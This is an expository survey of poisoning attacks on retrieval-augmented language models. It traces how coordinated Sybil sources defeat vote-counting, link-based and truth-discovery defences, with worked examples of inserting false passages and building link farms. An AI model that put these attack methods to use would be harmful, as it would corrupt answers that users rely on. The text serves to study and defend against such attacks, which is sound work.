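# Robustness of retrieval-augmented language models to poisoning from many coordinated sources

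## How false documents reach a language model's answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents that a search step has just fetched, as well as what it learned in training. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). An operator can update the system by replacing the document collection, without retraining the model. AI search engines and many company chatbots now use RAG.

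Anyone who can get a document into the collection, including an outsider, can try to change the system's answers. Retrieval poisoning means adding passages to the collection to make the system give a false answer. An obvious defence is to check how many sources support an answer and how reliable each one is, but one person can easily run many sources that agree with each other. Computer scientists were already proving theorems about this problem in 2002.

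### From question to answer

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an attacker who wants a system to answer "Tim Cook" when asked "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" The correct answer is Sam Altman.

Before anyone asks a question, the operator cuts the documents into short passages. Lewis and colleagues, for example, cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. A neural network called an encoder then turns each passage into a list of numbers, or vector, called the passage's embedding. Training has moved the vectors of questions closer to the vectors of passages that answer them. The operator stores all the passage vectors in an index.

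When the question arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector as well, and the retriever (the component that ranks passages) scores each passage p against the question q:

score(q, p) = E(q) · E(p)

The dot means multiplying the two lists position by position and adding the results. Real embeddings have hundreds of positions, but this example uses two. If the question's vector is (0.8, 0.6) and a passage about Altman's job has the vector (0.9, 0.5), the score is 0.72 + 0.30 = 1.02. A passage about Apple's shops with the vector (0.2, 0.3) scores 0.34. The retriever returns the k passages with the highest scores, which make up the top-k context. The value of k is small. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) mentions 20 to 100, Lewis and colleagues trained with 5 or 10, and many poisoning experiments use 5.

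Finally, the system pastes the question and the k passages into the input of a language model, the reader, which writes the answer. The reader also uses what it learned in training, so the passages do not fully determine its answer. On one standard question set, the system of Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.

### Relevance ignores truth and authorship

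The retrieval score measures how relevant a passage is to the question and does not penalise false statements. For the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", the sentence "Tim Cook is the CEO of OpenAI" is as relevant as the true sentence.

Retrievers can miss even obvious differences in meaning. *NevIR* (2023) tested them on pairs of documents that were identical except for a negation, with one question written to fit each document. Guessing gets both questions in a pair right 25% of the time (*Reproducing NevIR*, 2025), and the retrievers that embed question and passage separately did worse. Training on examples with negation helped considerably, so the result is partly out of date, but later work supports the more general finding. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports that retrievers' preference for short passages, for material near the beginning and for literal word overlap can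 outweigh factual evidence. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested eight retrievers and found that all of them favoured passages naming an answer the model already rated as likely, even when the passage stated the wrong relation. In *NONSENSE* (2026), meaningless strings scored closer to the question than the best relevant passage in 32 of 35 combinations of dataset and retriever. A fluent false passage on the right topic should be retrieved more easily than any of these texts.

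The score also ignores who is speaking. A passage is a piece of text, while a source is the site, account, publisher or person to which the text belongs, and one source may supply thousands of passages. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, write the collection as a union of sets, one for each source, and leave it to the application whether a source is a whole news site or a single politician's statements. Standard retrieval searches the union and never uses the labels. A sentence on OpenAI's own site and the same sentence on a blog that somebody registered last week get the same score. (Web search engines mix in other information about a site, so this describes the textbook pipeline better than it describes a commercial one.)

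### What the attacker can do

Most studies assume that the attacker can add documents to the collection but cannot read or delete existing ones. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) calls this insert-only access. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, also rule out modifying existing passages. The attacker cannot alter the retriever or the reader either. Studies differ on how much the attacker knows. Zou and colleagues test one attacker who has the retriever's parameters and another who has no access to the retriever. The first is plausible because many retrievers are free to download.

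Zou and colleagues list ordinary ways to insert false documents: editing Wikipedia, posting fake news, hosting a website and, for a company's private collection, being an employee. Editing Wikipedia doesn't fit neatly with the assumption that attackers cannot change other people's documents, but researchers count an edit as an insertion. Some attackers only want the system to refuse to answer. Targeted attacks, in which the attacker picks both the question and the false answer, are the ones that matter for source reliability.

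To succeed, a poisoned passage must rank high enough to enter the context and then lead the language model to give the false answer. Retrieval alone is not enough. When Zou and colleagues inserted passages that merely repeated the question, the retriever returned them every time, but the system gave the attacker's answer to only 3% of the questions.

### A few passages among millions

The retriever returns k passages, of which m are poisoned, so m/k is the attacker's share of the passages the reader receives. This notation follows *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (Li, Guo and Xu, 2026). A question is exposed when m is at least 1, and the attacker has a majority when m is more than half of k.

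Suppose the attacker adds three passages that name Tim Cook as OpenAI's CEO to a collection of 21 million. They make up about 0.000014% of the collection. If all three enter a context of five passages, m/k is 3/5, or 60%, roughly four million times their share of the collection. The collection's size gives little protection because nearly all of it is about something else. The three passages compete only with the few honest passages close to this question, and an attacker who knows the question can write text that is closer.

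Zou and colleagues placed five poisoned passages for each question in a collection of 2.7 million and retrieved the top five passages (k = 5). On average, about 4.8 of the five were poisoned. Poisoned passages do not always form a majority, however. In the main set-up of Li and colleagues, all three of the attacker's passages reached the top five for 52.9% of questions, but this fell to 19.9% when the passages had to be retrieved from the full index.

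Adding unpoisoned text therefore helps only if it is about the targeted question. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, added passages with the correct answer to a standard collection. The share of questions on which the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded fell from 62% to 11% with a medium addition and to 3% with a large one. Another attack in the benchmark still succeeded on 50% and 20% of questions, respectively. This defence is hard to plan because the operator would need to know in advance which questions an attacker will choose, and obscure questions have few unpoisoned passages. Retrieving more passages also dilutes the attack, since three poisoned passages can make up at most 30% of ten, but the attacker can add more.

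Studies seem to differ on how much it matters whether poisoned passages are in the majority. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), attacks like PoisonedRAG work only when poisoned texts outnumber the retrieved texts that give the correct answer. Li and colleagues held the question and the honest passages fixed and varied only the number of poisoned passages. They found that one poisoned passage in five produced the attacker's answer 48% of the time, compared with 58% for three. The two claims may be compatible, because honest passages are often on topic but do not state the answer. A single poisoned passage can therefore outnumber the correct ones while making up much less than half of the context. The difference between one and three poisoned passages is likely to matter much more for a defence that counts votes than for an undefended model.

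### Measuring an attack

The literature often uses three rates. Clean accuracy is the share of questions the system answers correctly without an attack. Exposure rate is how often at least one poisoned passage enters the context. Attack success rate is the share of targeted questions for which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. The numbers below are invented for an example with k = 5 and three poisoned passages per question.

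| Question | Answer with no attack | m | Answer under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Who is the CEO of OpenAI? | correct | 3 | attacker's |
| 2 | correct | 3 | attacker's |
| 3 | correct | 3 | attacker's |
| 4 | correct | 2 | attacker's |
| 5 | correct | 2 | correct |
| 6 | correct | 1 | correct |
| 7 | correct | 3 | "I don't know" |
| 8 | correct | 0 | correct |
| 9 | wrong | 3 | attacker's |
| 10 | wrong | 0 | wrong |

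Clean accuracy is 8 out of 10, and accuracy under attack is 3 out of 10. Eight questions are exposed (all but questions 8 and 10), and the attacker has a majority on five of them. The attack succeeds on five questions, so the attack success rate is 50%. Some papers divide by the exposed questions only, which gives 5 out of 8, or 62.5%.

In Question 7, the system no longer gives the right answer, but it doesn't give the attacker's wrong answer either, so attack success rate does not count the loss. Lee and Kim report that refusals and unrelated wrong answers made up 47% to 66% of all outputs under their attack. For one of their reader models, however, these outcomes already made up 52% of outputs without an attack, so identifying what the attack caused requires comparing each question's output with the one from the clean run.

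Attack success rates from different papers are hard to compare. On the same question set, PoisonedRAG without access to the retriever scored 97% in the original paper by Zou and colleagues and 62% in the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, even though retrieval of the poisoned passages was equally good in both. The gap must arise after retrieval, and part of it may come from grading. Zou and colleagues counted a success whenever the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the output, so an output that rejected it, such as "some pages say Tim Cook, but it is Sam Altman", would count. Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge the answers.

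### One page, many copies, many sources

In the toy table, m counts passages regardless of where they come from. False text can reach the reader in three different situations, which discussions of poisoning often fail to distinguish.

The simplest case is a single false page, such as a mistaken blog post. This usually gives m = 1, but if the operator has cut a long page into 100-word passages, several of them can be retrieved.

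A single site can also publish the same claim on many pages, so m may be 3 while the number of sources is still 1. An operator can largely deal with this by giving each source one vote, however many passages it supplies. Filters for near-duplicate text also help when the copies share their wording.

Poisoning is hard to defend against when it comes from many apparently independent sources. For example, one person might run three sites with different names, designs and wording. Each site is a Sybil, one of several apparently separate identities that a single actor controls. Giving each source one vote doesn't help, because the attacker gets three votes. Filters for copied text also fail if the attacker rewrites each passage. In a test by Lee and Kim, a word-overlap filter caught every group of near-identical copies but none of the groups with varied wording.

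A coalition is a group of passages or sources that support the same false answer by arrangement. Sybils that support one false answer form a coalition, and so do ten real bloggers paid to support it. Three newspapers that reprint the same mistaken agency report are not a coalition, because nobody arranged the error, but a system that counts them as three confirmations will be misled just as badly. Many experiments cannot distinguish these cases because they insert passages that belong to no site or account.

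### What a defence can go on

Agreement among sources is the most natural signal. In the weighted majority vote of Hwang and colleagues, the system answers the question once from each source's documents alone, and then chooses the answer u with the largest total weight:

answer = the u that maximises Σ vᵢ · 1[source i answers u]

Here vᵢ is a weight that reflects source i's reliability (the probability that its answer is correct), and the bracket is 1 if source i gives the answer u and 0 otherwise. With equal weights, this is a majority vote. If the system estimates the weights from how often sources agree with each other, a coalition can influence the weights as well as the vote.

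A system can also use signals from outside the documents. *MIRAGE* (2026) has a fixed table of trust by type of web domain: 0.90 for encyclopedias, 0.80 for government and academic sites, 0.70 for major news outlets, 0.50 for .com addresses and 0.20 for forums. An attacker cannot raise these numbers by writing more pages. But in a plain weighted vote with these values, three .com sites naming Cook (1.50 in total) would still beat two major news outlets naming Altman (1.40). MIRAGE instead gives the table only a secondary role and lets agreement among several sources override it, so it still relies heavily on agreement, which a coalition can fake.

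The remaining signal is any trace of coordination among the passages. Passages that an attacker writes for one question and one false answer tend to lie unusually close to the question and to each other in embedding space. Li and colleagues look for such clusters among the retrieved passages and remove them, so agreement becomes a reason for suspicion. But honest passages about the same fact also lie close together, so the filter sometimes removes the only good evidence.

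## 2002 to 2006: Why cheap identities break reputation scores

Giving each source one vote works only if the system can tell when two sources have the same owner. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) explained why this is difficult and gave Sybils their name. The paper is about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers store files and run calculations for each other. Users protect themselves against a bad machine by giving the same job to several machines, but this doesn't help if they are all really the same machine.

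### Testing identities without an authority

Douceur distinguishes entities, the real participants, from the identities they present to others. An honest entity presents one identity, while a faulty one may present many. Entities communicate by broadcasting messages into a shared network, so nobody can see which entity sent a message. In other respects the model favours the defender, so a defence that fails in the model would also fail on a real network. For example, every message arrives within a fixed time, and attackers cannot block anyone else's messages.

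Cryptographic signatures don't solve the problem because, although they can show that two messages have the same signer, they can't show that two signing keys belong to different people.

Without an authority to vouch for identities, a participant can test them directly by setting a task that one entity could not complete for two identities. In Douceur's example, each identity receives a random number and must find other numbers that, when scrambled together with it by a standard function, give a result ending in n zeros. Each extra zero roughly doubles the work, but checking a solution takes a single calculation.

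But such a test only measures resources. The weakest honest participant has to be able to pass, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass ρ times. If the weakest participant has an old laptop, an attacker with 100 times its computing power can get 100 identities.

Timing matters even more, because if the tests do not all happen at once, the attacker can solve one puzzle, register an identity, and use the same computer for the next one, with no limit on the number of identities. Storage tests are a partial exception, because a participant can keep checking that every identity still holds the data it was given, but they would take up most of everyone's storage. Websites face the same timing problem when they make new users perform a computation or pass a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software), two measures that Traupman mentions. People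 register one at a time, so these measures increase the work needed for each fake account without capping the total.

The alternative is to let accepted identities vouch for new ones. If a newcomer needs q accepted identities to vouch for it, q attackers who have been accepted can together vouch for as many fake identities as they like. A single attacker can do the same after passing enough direct tests to get q identities.

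Vouching also fails if honest participants test identities at different times. An attacker with one ordinary machine can present a first identity to q honest participants, a second identity to another q, and so on. With 1,000 honest participants and q = 10, the attacker gets 100 accepted identities. A system that can tolerate a third of all identities being fake can then tolerate only one faulty entity in 300.

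Douceur concludes that a system without an identification authority needs all participants to have nearly equal resources and to test all identities at the same time. If it relies on vouching, it must also require more vouchers than there are faulty participants in the whole system. He considers these conditions unrealistic for any large network. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* later sorted 90 papers on the problem and found that about half either recommended certification, as Douceur had, or offered no solution.

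Some systems implicitly depend on an authority. One of Douceur's examples is a file storage system that identified machines partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on the body that allocates those addresses. He warned that a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses would unintentionally remove much of the protection this provided.

For websites, the closest equivalent is the domain name. Registering a domain costs money but does not show whether it shares an owner with another domain. According to Computing Reviews' *Adversarial Information Retrieval*, spammers spread the cost by creating many subdomains under one registered name, or avoid it by using free blog hosts. They can also build their sites over several years, so Douceur's timing problem would apply even to a demanding test at registration.

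These results are about how many identities an attacker can obtain. A system might still limit what those identities can do. Reputation scores are meant to do this, for example by letting the system ignore newcomers until others have shown trust in them.

### The copying argument

A trust graph has a node for each participant and an arrow from one node to another if the first participant has expressed trust in the second. Tang (2008), in *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems*, uses the same model for websites that link to each other and for buyers who rate sellers. Each arrow can have a number for how much trust it represents. A reputation function F takes the whole graph G and gives each node v a score, F(G, v).

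The function is symmetric if names make no difference. Formally, for every relabelling π of the nodes,

F(π(G), π(v)) = F(G, v)

A reputation function is symmetric if two nodes that swap names along with all their arrows also swap scores, so no node gets special treatment. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric function can stop Sybils from improving their owner's rank.

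The proof starts with a graph that contains the attacker v and several honest nodes, at least one of which ranks above v. The attacker copies the whole graph by creating a fake twin of every node, including v, and drawing an arrow between two twins wherever there is one between the originals. No honest node has to trust any of the twins.

The new graph has two halves with exactly the same structure. Swapping the name of every node with that of its twin leaves the graph unchanged, so a symmetric function must give each node the same score as its twin. If v itself now has the highest score, the attack has already worked. Otherwise, some honest node w has the highest score. Its twin w′ belongs to the attacker and has the same score, so no node outranks w′.

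The only exception is to give everyone the same score, which Tang points out cannot be manipulated but is useless. A real attacker rarely needs to copy the whole graph. *Incentives in online systems II* (Loiseau, 2016) gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric function is safe even if the attacker can add only one node. Methods that infer reliability from agreement on facts face a similar problem if they initially treat all sources alike.

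### A link farm on a small web

PageRank, the algorithm Google's founders developed for ranking web pages, is symmetric. It models an imaginary reader who usually clicks a random link on the current page but sometimes jumps to a random page on the web. A page's score reflects how often the reader visits it.

Let the reader follow a link 80% of the time and jump 20% of the time. The score of page v is then

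score(v) = 0.2 + 0.8 × Σ score(u) / links(u)

The sum runs over all pages u that link to v, and links(u) is the number of links on page u. (The usual formula also divides the 0.2 by the total number of pages, which changes the scale but not the ranking.)

Suppose a popular page H correctly names Sam Altman as OpenAI's CEO. Three other honest pages, A, B and C, each link to H, and H links back to all three. The attacker's page T names Tim Cook, and nobody links to it, so it scores 0.2.

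The attacker now creates n farm pages, each of which links only to T, and T links back to all of them. If f is the score of one farm page, then

f = 0.2 + 0.8 × T/n

T = 0.2 + 0.8 × n × f

Substituting the first equation into the second gives T = 0.2 + 0.16n + 0.64T, so

T = (0.2 + 0.16n) / 0.36 ≈ 0.56 + 0.44n

Each new farm page adds about 0.44 to T's score. The honest pages are arranged the same way with n = 3, so H scores 1.89. T therefore ties with H at three farm pages, as expected from the copying argument, and moves ahead at four. With 100, T scores 45.

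The farm works because the imaginary reader sometimes jumps to each new page, which gives the page a little score to pass on. Creating another page on an existing server costs almost nothing.

### Starting from trusted pages

TrustRank, a 2004 method for fighting web spam, has people choose a set of trustworthy seed pages. The reader jumps only to these seeds, so a new page gets no score just for existing.

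If H is the only seed, only H receives score from jumps. To keep the numbers comparable, H gets 0.8, the total that the four honest pages received from jumps before, and now scores 2.22. With no link from an honest page to the farm, the farm's equations become f = 0.8 × T/n and T = 0.8 × n × f. Substituting the first into the second gives T = 0.64T, so T = 0 however many pages the attacker builds.

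The attacker can still buy a link. Suppose A sells one to T while keeping its link to H. A scores 0.46 and passes 0.8 × 0.46/2 = 0.184 to T. If T also links to a farm that links back, 64% of T's score returns to it, which raises the score to 0.184/0.36 ≈ 0.51.

| Situation | H | A | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| PageRank, no farm | 1.89 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| PageRank, 3 farm pages | 1.89 | 0.70 | 1.89 |
| PageRank, 10 farm pages | 1.89 | 0.70 | 5.00 |
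| PageRank, 100 farm pages | 1.89 | 0.70 | 45.00 |
| Seed H, any farm, no bought link | 2.22 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Seed H, link bought from A, no farm | 1.71 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Seed H, link bought from A, any farm | 1.71 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

One bought link therefore puts T above A, B and C but leaves it well below H. The farm still multiplies the value of the bought link by about 2.8, but a single farm page has the same effect as a thousand. To overtake H in this example, the attacker would have to buy links from all four honest pages, including H.

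The copying argument no longer works because the score is asymmetric. The attacker can build a copy of H with the same links, but the copy is not a seed, so swapping the two changes the calculation.

Seeds have a cost for honest newcomers. A new and accurate page without links from the trusted part of the web scores 0, just like the attacker's page. Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues (2018), in *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense*, analyse the contest between search engines and spammers as a game, and consider how much a defence distorts the ranking as well as how well it resists spam. Somebody also has to choose the seeds, which brings back a small version of Douceur's central authority. (It need not be the same authority for everyone, since each user could start from their own list.)

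*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes a working system of this kind. It has run since September 2023 on Tournesol, a website where users compare YouTube videos to decide which should be recommended more widely. Trust begins with users who have an email address at a domain where it is hard to create many accounts, such as the World Health Organization's, and spreads when users vouch for each other. Users have a positive trust score only if a chain of vouches connects them to one of these starting users.

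Hoang and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage any user can do by vouching. If β is the share of trust passed on at each step, a user's vouches can change the total of all trust scores by at most β/(1 − β) times the trust that the user received from others. Tournesol uses β = 0.8, so the limit is four times the trust received. The farm with one bought link reaches exactly this limit. T received 0.18 from A, and linking to the farm added 0.73 to the combined score of T and the farm pages.

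Tournesol also gives strangers some influence, but it caps the extra voting weight of insufficiently trusted users on each video at 2 plus 10% of the total trust of the users who rated it. If that total is 30, the strangers share at most 5 extra votes, however many of them there are. Sybils could still take most of those votes from honest newcomers.

### What a flow-based score guarantees

Another asymmetric method treats trust as water flowing through pipes. Each arrow in the graph is a pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust, and a node's score is the largest flow that can reach it from a trusted start s. If the pipes from honest nodes into the attacker's group have a total capacity of 2, no Sybil can score more than 2, however many others the attacker adds, because all flow to a Sybil must pass through those pipes.

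The protection depends on an honest starting node and on honest nodes being careful about whom they trust. If the attacker persuades many honest nodes to trust a Sybil, the capacity into the group grows and the limit rises with it.

Even when these conditions hold, Sybils can improve their owner's rank under this max-flow score, although they cannot raise the owner's score. In the terms Loiseau uses, the score is value-sybilproof but not rank-sybilproof. Suppose s trusts the attacker v with capacity 2 and an honest node w with capacity 1, and v trusts w with capacity 2. Then w scores 3 and v scores 2. The attacker can split v into one identity that receives trust from s and another that gives trust to w, with no link between them. The first still scores 2, but w falls to 1, so the attacker now ranks above w.

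PathRank, which ranks nodes by their shortest path from the start, prevents this too. Only nodes farther away than v depend on a path through v, and they already rank below it, so v cannot improve its rank by cutting them off. But this ranking ignores how many independent paths lead to a node. Tang found more generally that reputation systems that are harder to manipulate tend to make less use of the available information.

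Max-flow has a bigger problem in a system that counts votes. It computes each node's score separately, so the same trust can count many times. If s trusts v with capacity 1 and v trusts 1,000 Sybils with capacity 1 each, each Sybil scores 1. A majority vote weighted by these scores would give the attacker 1,000 votes. Seed-based walks don't have this problem, because pages have to share the score that reaches them. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021), which studies networks whose members do work for each other, also proposes stronger requirements than those of Cheng and Friedman.

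### Limiting Sybils by their links to honest users

SybilGuard, published in 2006, applied the same reasoning to social networks. An attacker can create any number of accounts and make them all friends with each other, but each friendship with an honest user requires that user's consent. The network therefore has an honest region and a Sybil region, connected by friendships called attack edges. An honest user accepts a stranger only if their random routes through the network meet. When there are few attack edges, routes from the honest region seldom enter the Sybil region.

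Suppose 10,000 honest users have 20 honest friends each, and the attacker has 10 attack edges. A walk starts at a random honest user and moves to a random friend at each step. The honest users' friend lists have about 200,000 entries in total, 10 of which are Sybils. The chance of crossing into the Sybil region is therefore about 1 in 20,000 per step, or at most 0.15% over 30 steps. This limit does not depend on the number of Sybils, but it rises to about 15% if the attacker has 1,000 attack edges.

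The walk must also be long enough to reach honest users in every part of the network. If honest users form communities with few friendships between them, such as speakers of different languages, an honest user in one community can look much like a Sybil to a user in another.

Later methods tried to make better use of what an operator already knows. *SybilBelief* (Gong, Frank and Mittal, 2013) starts from a few accounts known to be honest and, where possible, a few known Sybils. It then estimates how likely every other account is to be honest based on its neighbours, the accounts it is connected to. In the basic rule, each neighbour counts as +1 if honest and −1 if a Sybil. With a connection strength of 1 and no other information, an account with three honest neighbours and one Sybil neighbour has a total of 2, so its probability of being honest is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%.

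When neighbours' labels are unknown, the method passes estimates back and forth between connected accounts. Gong and colleagues report that it needs one known account in each community, and that in some of their tests it still worked when up to 49% of the starting labels were wrong. They criticise SybilLimit and SybilInfer, two earlier successors of SybilGuard, for starting from a single account believed to be honest, because the results then depend on that belief being right.

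All these methods assume that attack edges are scarce, but the evidence from real networks is mixed. Gong and colleagues cite an analysis of RenRen, then China's largest social network, which found that its friendship graph did not meet this assumption. Other researchers found that the assumption did hold on Tuenti, an invitation-only Spanish network, and that a ranking method based on it worked reasonably well. The difference is probably in how much effort a connection takes, since accepting a stranger's friend request takes one click. Operators can improve a poor graph by giving more weight to friends who interact, or by first removing honest accounts that attackers have taken over.

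On the open web, attack edges can be even easier to create. Computing Reviews describes scripts that post blog comments containing links, so an attacker can get a link from an honest site without its owner's agreement. A method that counts every hyperlink as a sign of trust would therefore probably fail there as it would on RenRen, unless the operator first discards links that the site's owner did not place.

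## 2007 to 2021: Inferring reliability from agreement

Truth discovery estimates a website's reliability from what it states rather than from the links it receives. A link shows at most that somebody found the site useful, and useful sites can still be wrong. The method assumes that sources which state true facts are reliable, and that facts which reliable sources state are true. Since neither the true facts nor the reliable sources are known in advance, the algorithm starts with an initial guess for one, uses it to estimate the other, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

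### Estimating facts and sources together

*Truth discovery with multiple conflicting information providers on the web* (2007) applied this idea to websites that disagree, for example about the specifications of a product. Its method, TruthFinder, first gives every site the same trust score t and then alternates between two calculations:

confidence(f) = 1 − Π (1 − t(s)), over all sites s that state f

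t(s) = the average confidence of the facts that s states

The first formula gives the chance that at least one of the sites stating f is right, if their errors are independent. When three sites with a trust score of 0.9 name Tim Cook as OpenAI's CEO, the confidence in Cook is 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999. If three other sites with the same score name Sam Altman, the confidence in Altman is also 0.999, because the formula ignores sites that disagree. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) criticises the formula for this. TruthFinder's inventors knew that the formula's confidence scores were too high and added a dampening factor to reduce them.

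Dawid and Skene had proposed a statistical model for the same problem in 1979. Researchers now use it for crowdsourcing, in which many people label images or texts for small payments and nobody knows the right labels. The model gives each worker a confusion matrix, a table of how likely they are to give each label to each kind of item. One worker might label nearly every cat correctly but label a third of the sheep as dogs. Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, describe how an algorithm called expectation maximisation (EM) fits the model. EM can start from the majority label for each item. It estimates every worker's table by comparing their labels with the current guess, uses the tables to recalculate how probable each label is, and repeats both steps. It can end with poor estimates if the starting guess is bad.

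The model is simpler if each worker i is right with a single probability wᵢ and spreads their mistakes evenly over the wrong labels. With L possible labels, all equally common, and known accuracies, the best rule is a weighted majority vote with the weight

vᵢ = ln((L − 1)wᵢ / (1 − wᵢ))

For yes-or-no questions, a worker who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and one who guesses at random gets 0. The first worker therefore outvotes five workers like the second.

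In practice the system has to estimate the accuracies, and a worker who happens to agree with every current guess would get an infinite weight. Li and Yu therefore use a simpler weight in their iterative weighted majority vote:

1. Give every worker a weight of 1.
2. Choose the label with the largest total weight for each item.
3. Estimate wᵢ as the share of worker i's labels that match the chosen ones.
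4. Set the weight to L·wᵢ − 1 and return to step 2, until nothing changes.

In their simulations this was as accurate as EM and took much less computing time. Hwang and colleagues later used the same kind of iteration to weight sources in RAG.

### Why the errors need to be independent

All these models assume that workers' mistakes are independent given the right answer. Li and Yu prove that under this assumption, a plain majority vote gets every item right with a probability that approaches 1 as the crowd grows, provided average accuracy stays above 1/L, the accuracy of random guessing among L answers. If average accuracy stays below 1/L, the error rate approaches 100%.

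Coordinated workers break the assumption. Suppose 100 honest workers answer a question with four options. 80 of them are right, and the other 20 split evenly among the wrong options, giving each about 7 votes. If further workers who are always wrong also split evenly, it takes roughly 220 of them to outvote the correct answer, because each wrong option needs about 80 votes. If they all choose the same wrong option, 74 are enough.

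Reweighting helps whichever side wins the first vote. Suppose three honest sources answer ten yes-or-no questions correctly, while some Sybils lie on one and answer the other nine truthfully. With two Sybils, the honest sources win every vote. The Sybils match the chosen answers 90% of the time, so their weight falls to 0.8, and the truth wins the contested question by 3 to 1.6 instead of 3 to 2. With four Sybils, the lie wins the first vote. The honest sources then appear 90% accurate, so their weight falls to 0.8, and the lie wins the next round by 4 to 2.4 instead of 4 to 3.

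Li and Yu also prove an error bound for a version that reweights only once, on yes-or-no questions that every worker answers. With 31 workers, the bound requires an average accuracy of at least 64%, so that the initial majority vote already approximates the truth well.

### The same votes in two different worlds

Suppose sources A, B and C name Altman as the CEO of OpenAI, while D, E and F name Cook. A, B and C could be honest and the others Sybils, or Cook could be the CEO and the roles reversed. The table of who said what is the same in both cases. A deterministic method that uses only this table must give the same answer in both, so it is wrong in at least one. A randomized method names Altman with the same probability in both cases, so it cannot be right more than half the time in both.

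The argument applies to every method that calculates its weights from the votes, however many rounds it runs. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because if the two groups agree on a thousand other questions, swapping them still leaves the table unchanged. This resembles Cheng and Friedman's proof about link-based reputation, in which the attacker builds a copy of the honest network.

If the groups differ in size, an operator can assume that the larger one is honest. Most truth discovery methods depend on some version of this assumption, but Douceur's results give no reason to expect it to hold where one party can easily create many identities. The alternative is to use information other than the claims themselves. *Generalized fact finding* criticises the usual methods for considering only "who claims what", and adds the attributes of the sources and the confidence of the software that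 extracted the claims. A source attribute helps against Sybils only if it is hard to copy.

*Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) shows how the problem grows as the attacker's share of the votes approaches half. In the paper's model, each of n experts reports whether an event looks likely or unlikely. k of them are adversaries who know the truth, see all the honest reports and can collude. The aggregator must turn the reports into a forecast without knowing how the honest experts' errors are related.

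When the adversaries' share is small enough and the loss is the distance between the forecast and the truth, the best forecast is the average of the reports left after discarding the k lowest and k highest. With ten experts and k = 3, seven "likely" reports and three "unlikely" ones leave four "likely" reports, so the forecast is 100%. An even split leaves two of each, so the forecast is 50%.

Guo and Kong compare this with an ideal forecaster who sees only the honest reports and knows how they are related. The extra loss the adversaries cause is at most proportional to γ/(1 − 2γ), where γ is their share of the experts. The ratio is 0.125 for a share of 10%, 2 for 40% and 24.5 for 49%. The limit depends on the share, not the total number of experts, so a larger panel is no safer if the attacker can add adversaries at the same rate. The operator also needs to know k, which Sybils hide.

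### Shared errors as evidence of copying

Dong and colleagues wanted to stop copied answers from counting as independent votes. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers. Two sources may give the same correct answer because both know it, but there are many ways to be wrong, so independent sources seldom make the same mistake.

Their model makes this precise with three numbers. ε is the chance that a source's own answer is false, n is the number of possible false answers, and c is the chance that a copier copies a given answer instead of finding its own. For two independent sources,

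P(same true answer) = (1 − ε)²

P(same false answer) = ε²/n

If one copies from the other, the probabilities become

P(same true answer) = c(1 − ε) + (1 − c)(1 − ε)²

P(same false answer) = cε + (1 − c)ε²/n

In this example, the error rate is 0.2, there are ten possible false answers, and the copying probability is 0.8. The likelihood ratio in the last column is how many times more probable each observation is if one source copies from the other than if the two are independent.

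| Observation | If independent | If one copies | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same true answer | 0.64 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| Same false answer | 0.004 | 0.1608 | about 40 |
| Different answers | 0.356 | 0.0712 | 0.2 |

One shared falsehood is therefore about as much evidence of copying as 20 shared truths. Suppose the prior probability that any two sources are linked by copying is 20%. Three shared truths raise it to 30%, while two shared truths and one shared falsehood raise it to 94%.

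The system then gives less weight to answers that are probably copies. It counts an answer's supporters one by one, multiplying each supporter's vote by 1 − c × P for every supporter already counted, where P is the probability that one of the two copied the other. If that probability is 94% for each pair among three sources, their votes are 1, 0.25 and 0.06, or 1.31 in total. Two sources with a 30% probability get votes of 1 and 0.76, or 1.76 in total, so they outweigh the three.

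This worked on real data in which nobody was trying to deceive the system. Dong and colleagues used 24,364 listings from 877 online bookstores to work out who wrote 1,263 books, and checked 100 of the books against their covers. A plain vote gave the right author list for 71% of these. The figure rose to 79% when the method estimated each store's accuracy, 83% when it detected copying, and 87% when it did both. Popularity was a poor guide to accuracy. A vote among only the ten stores that others seemed to copy most was right for 58% of the books.

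Methods that estimate sources' accuracy without detecting copying can be less accurate than a plain vote, as they were in a simulation where 80% of the sources were copiers. A widely copied falsehood made its sources look accurate, which also gave their other false answers more weight.

### When the falsehood counts as true

In the bookstore test, the researchers could check the results against the book covers, but the algorithm had no access to them. Detecting copying requires knowing which answers are false, but identifying the false answers requires discounting copies. Dong and colleagues deal with this circularity by alternating between the two estimates. They warn that the algorithm must allow for copying from the first round, because otherwise a widely copied source can win the vote, and its copiers will then appear to share only true answers.

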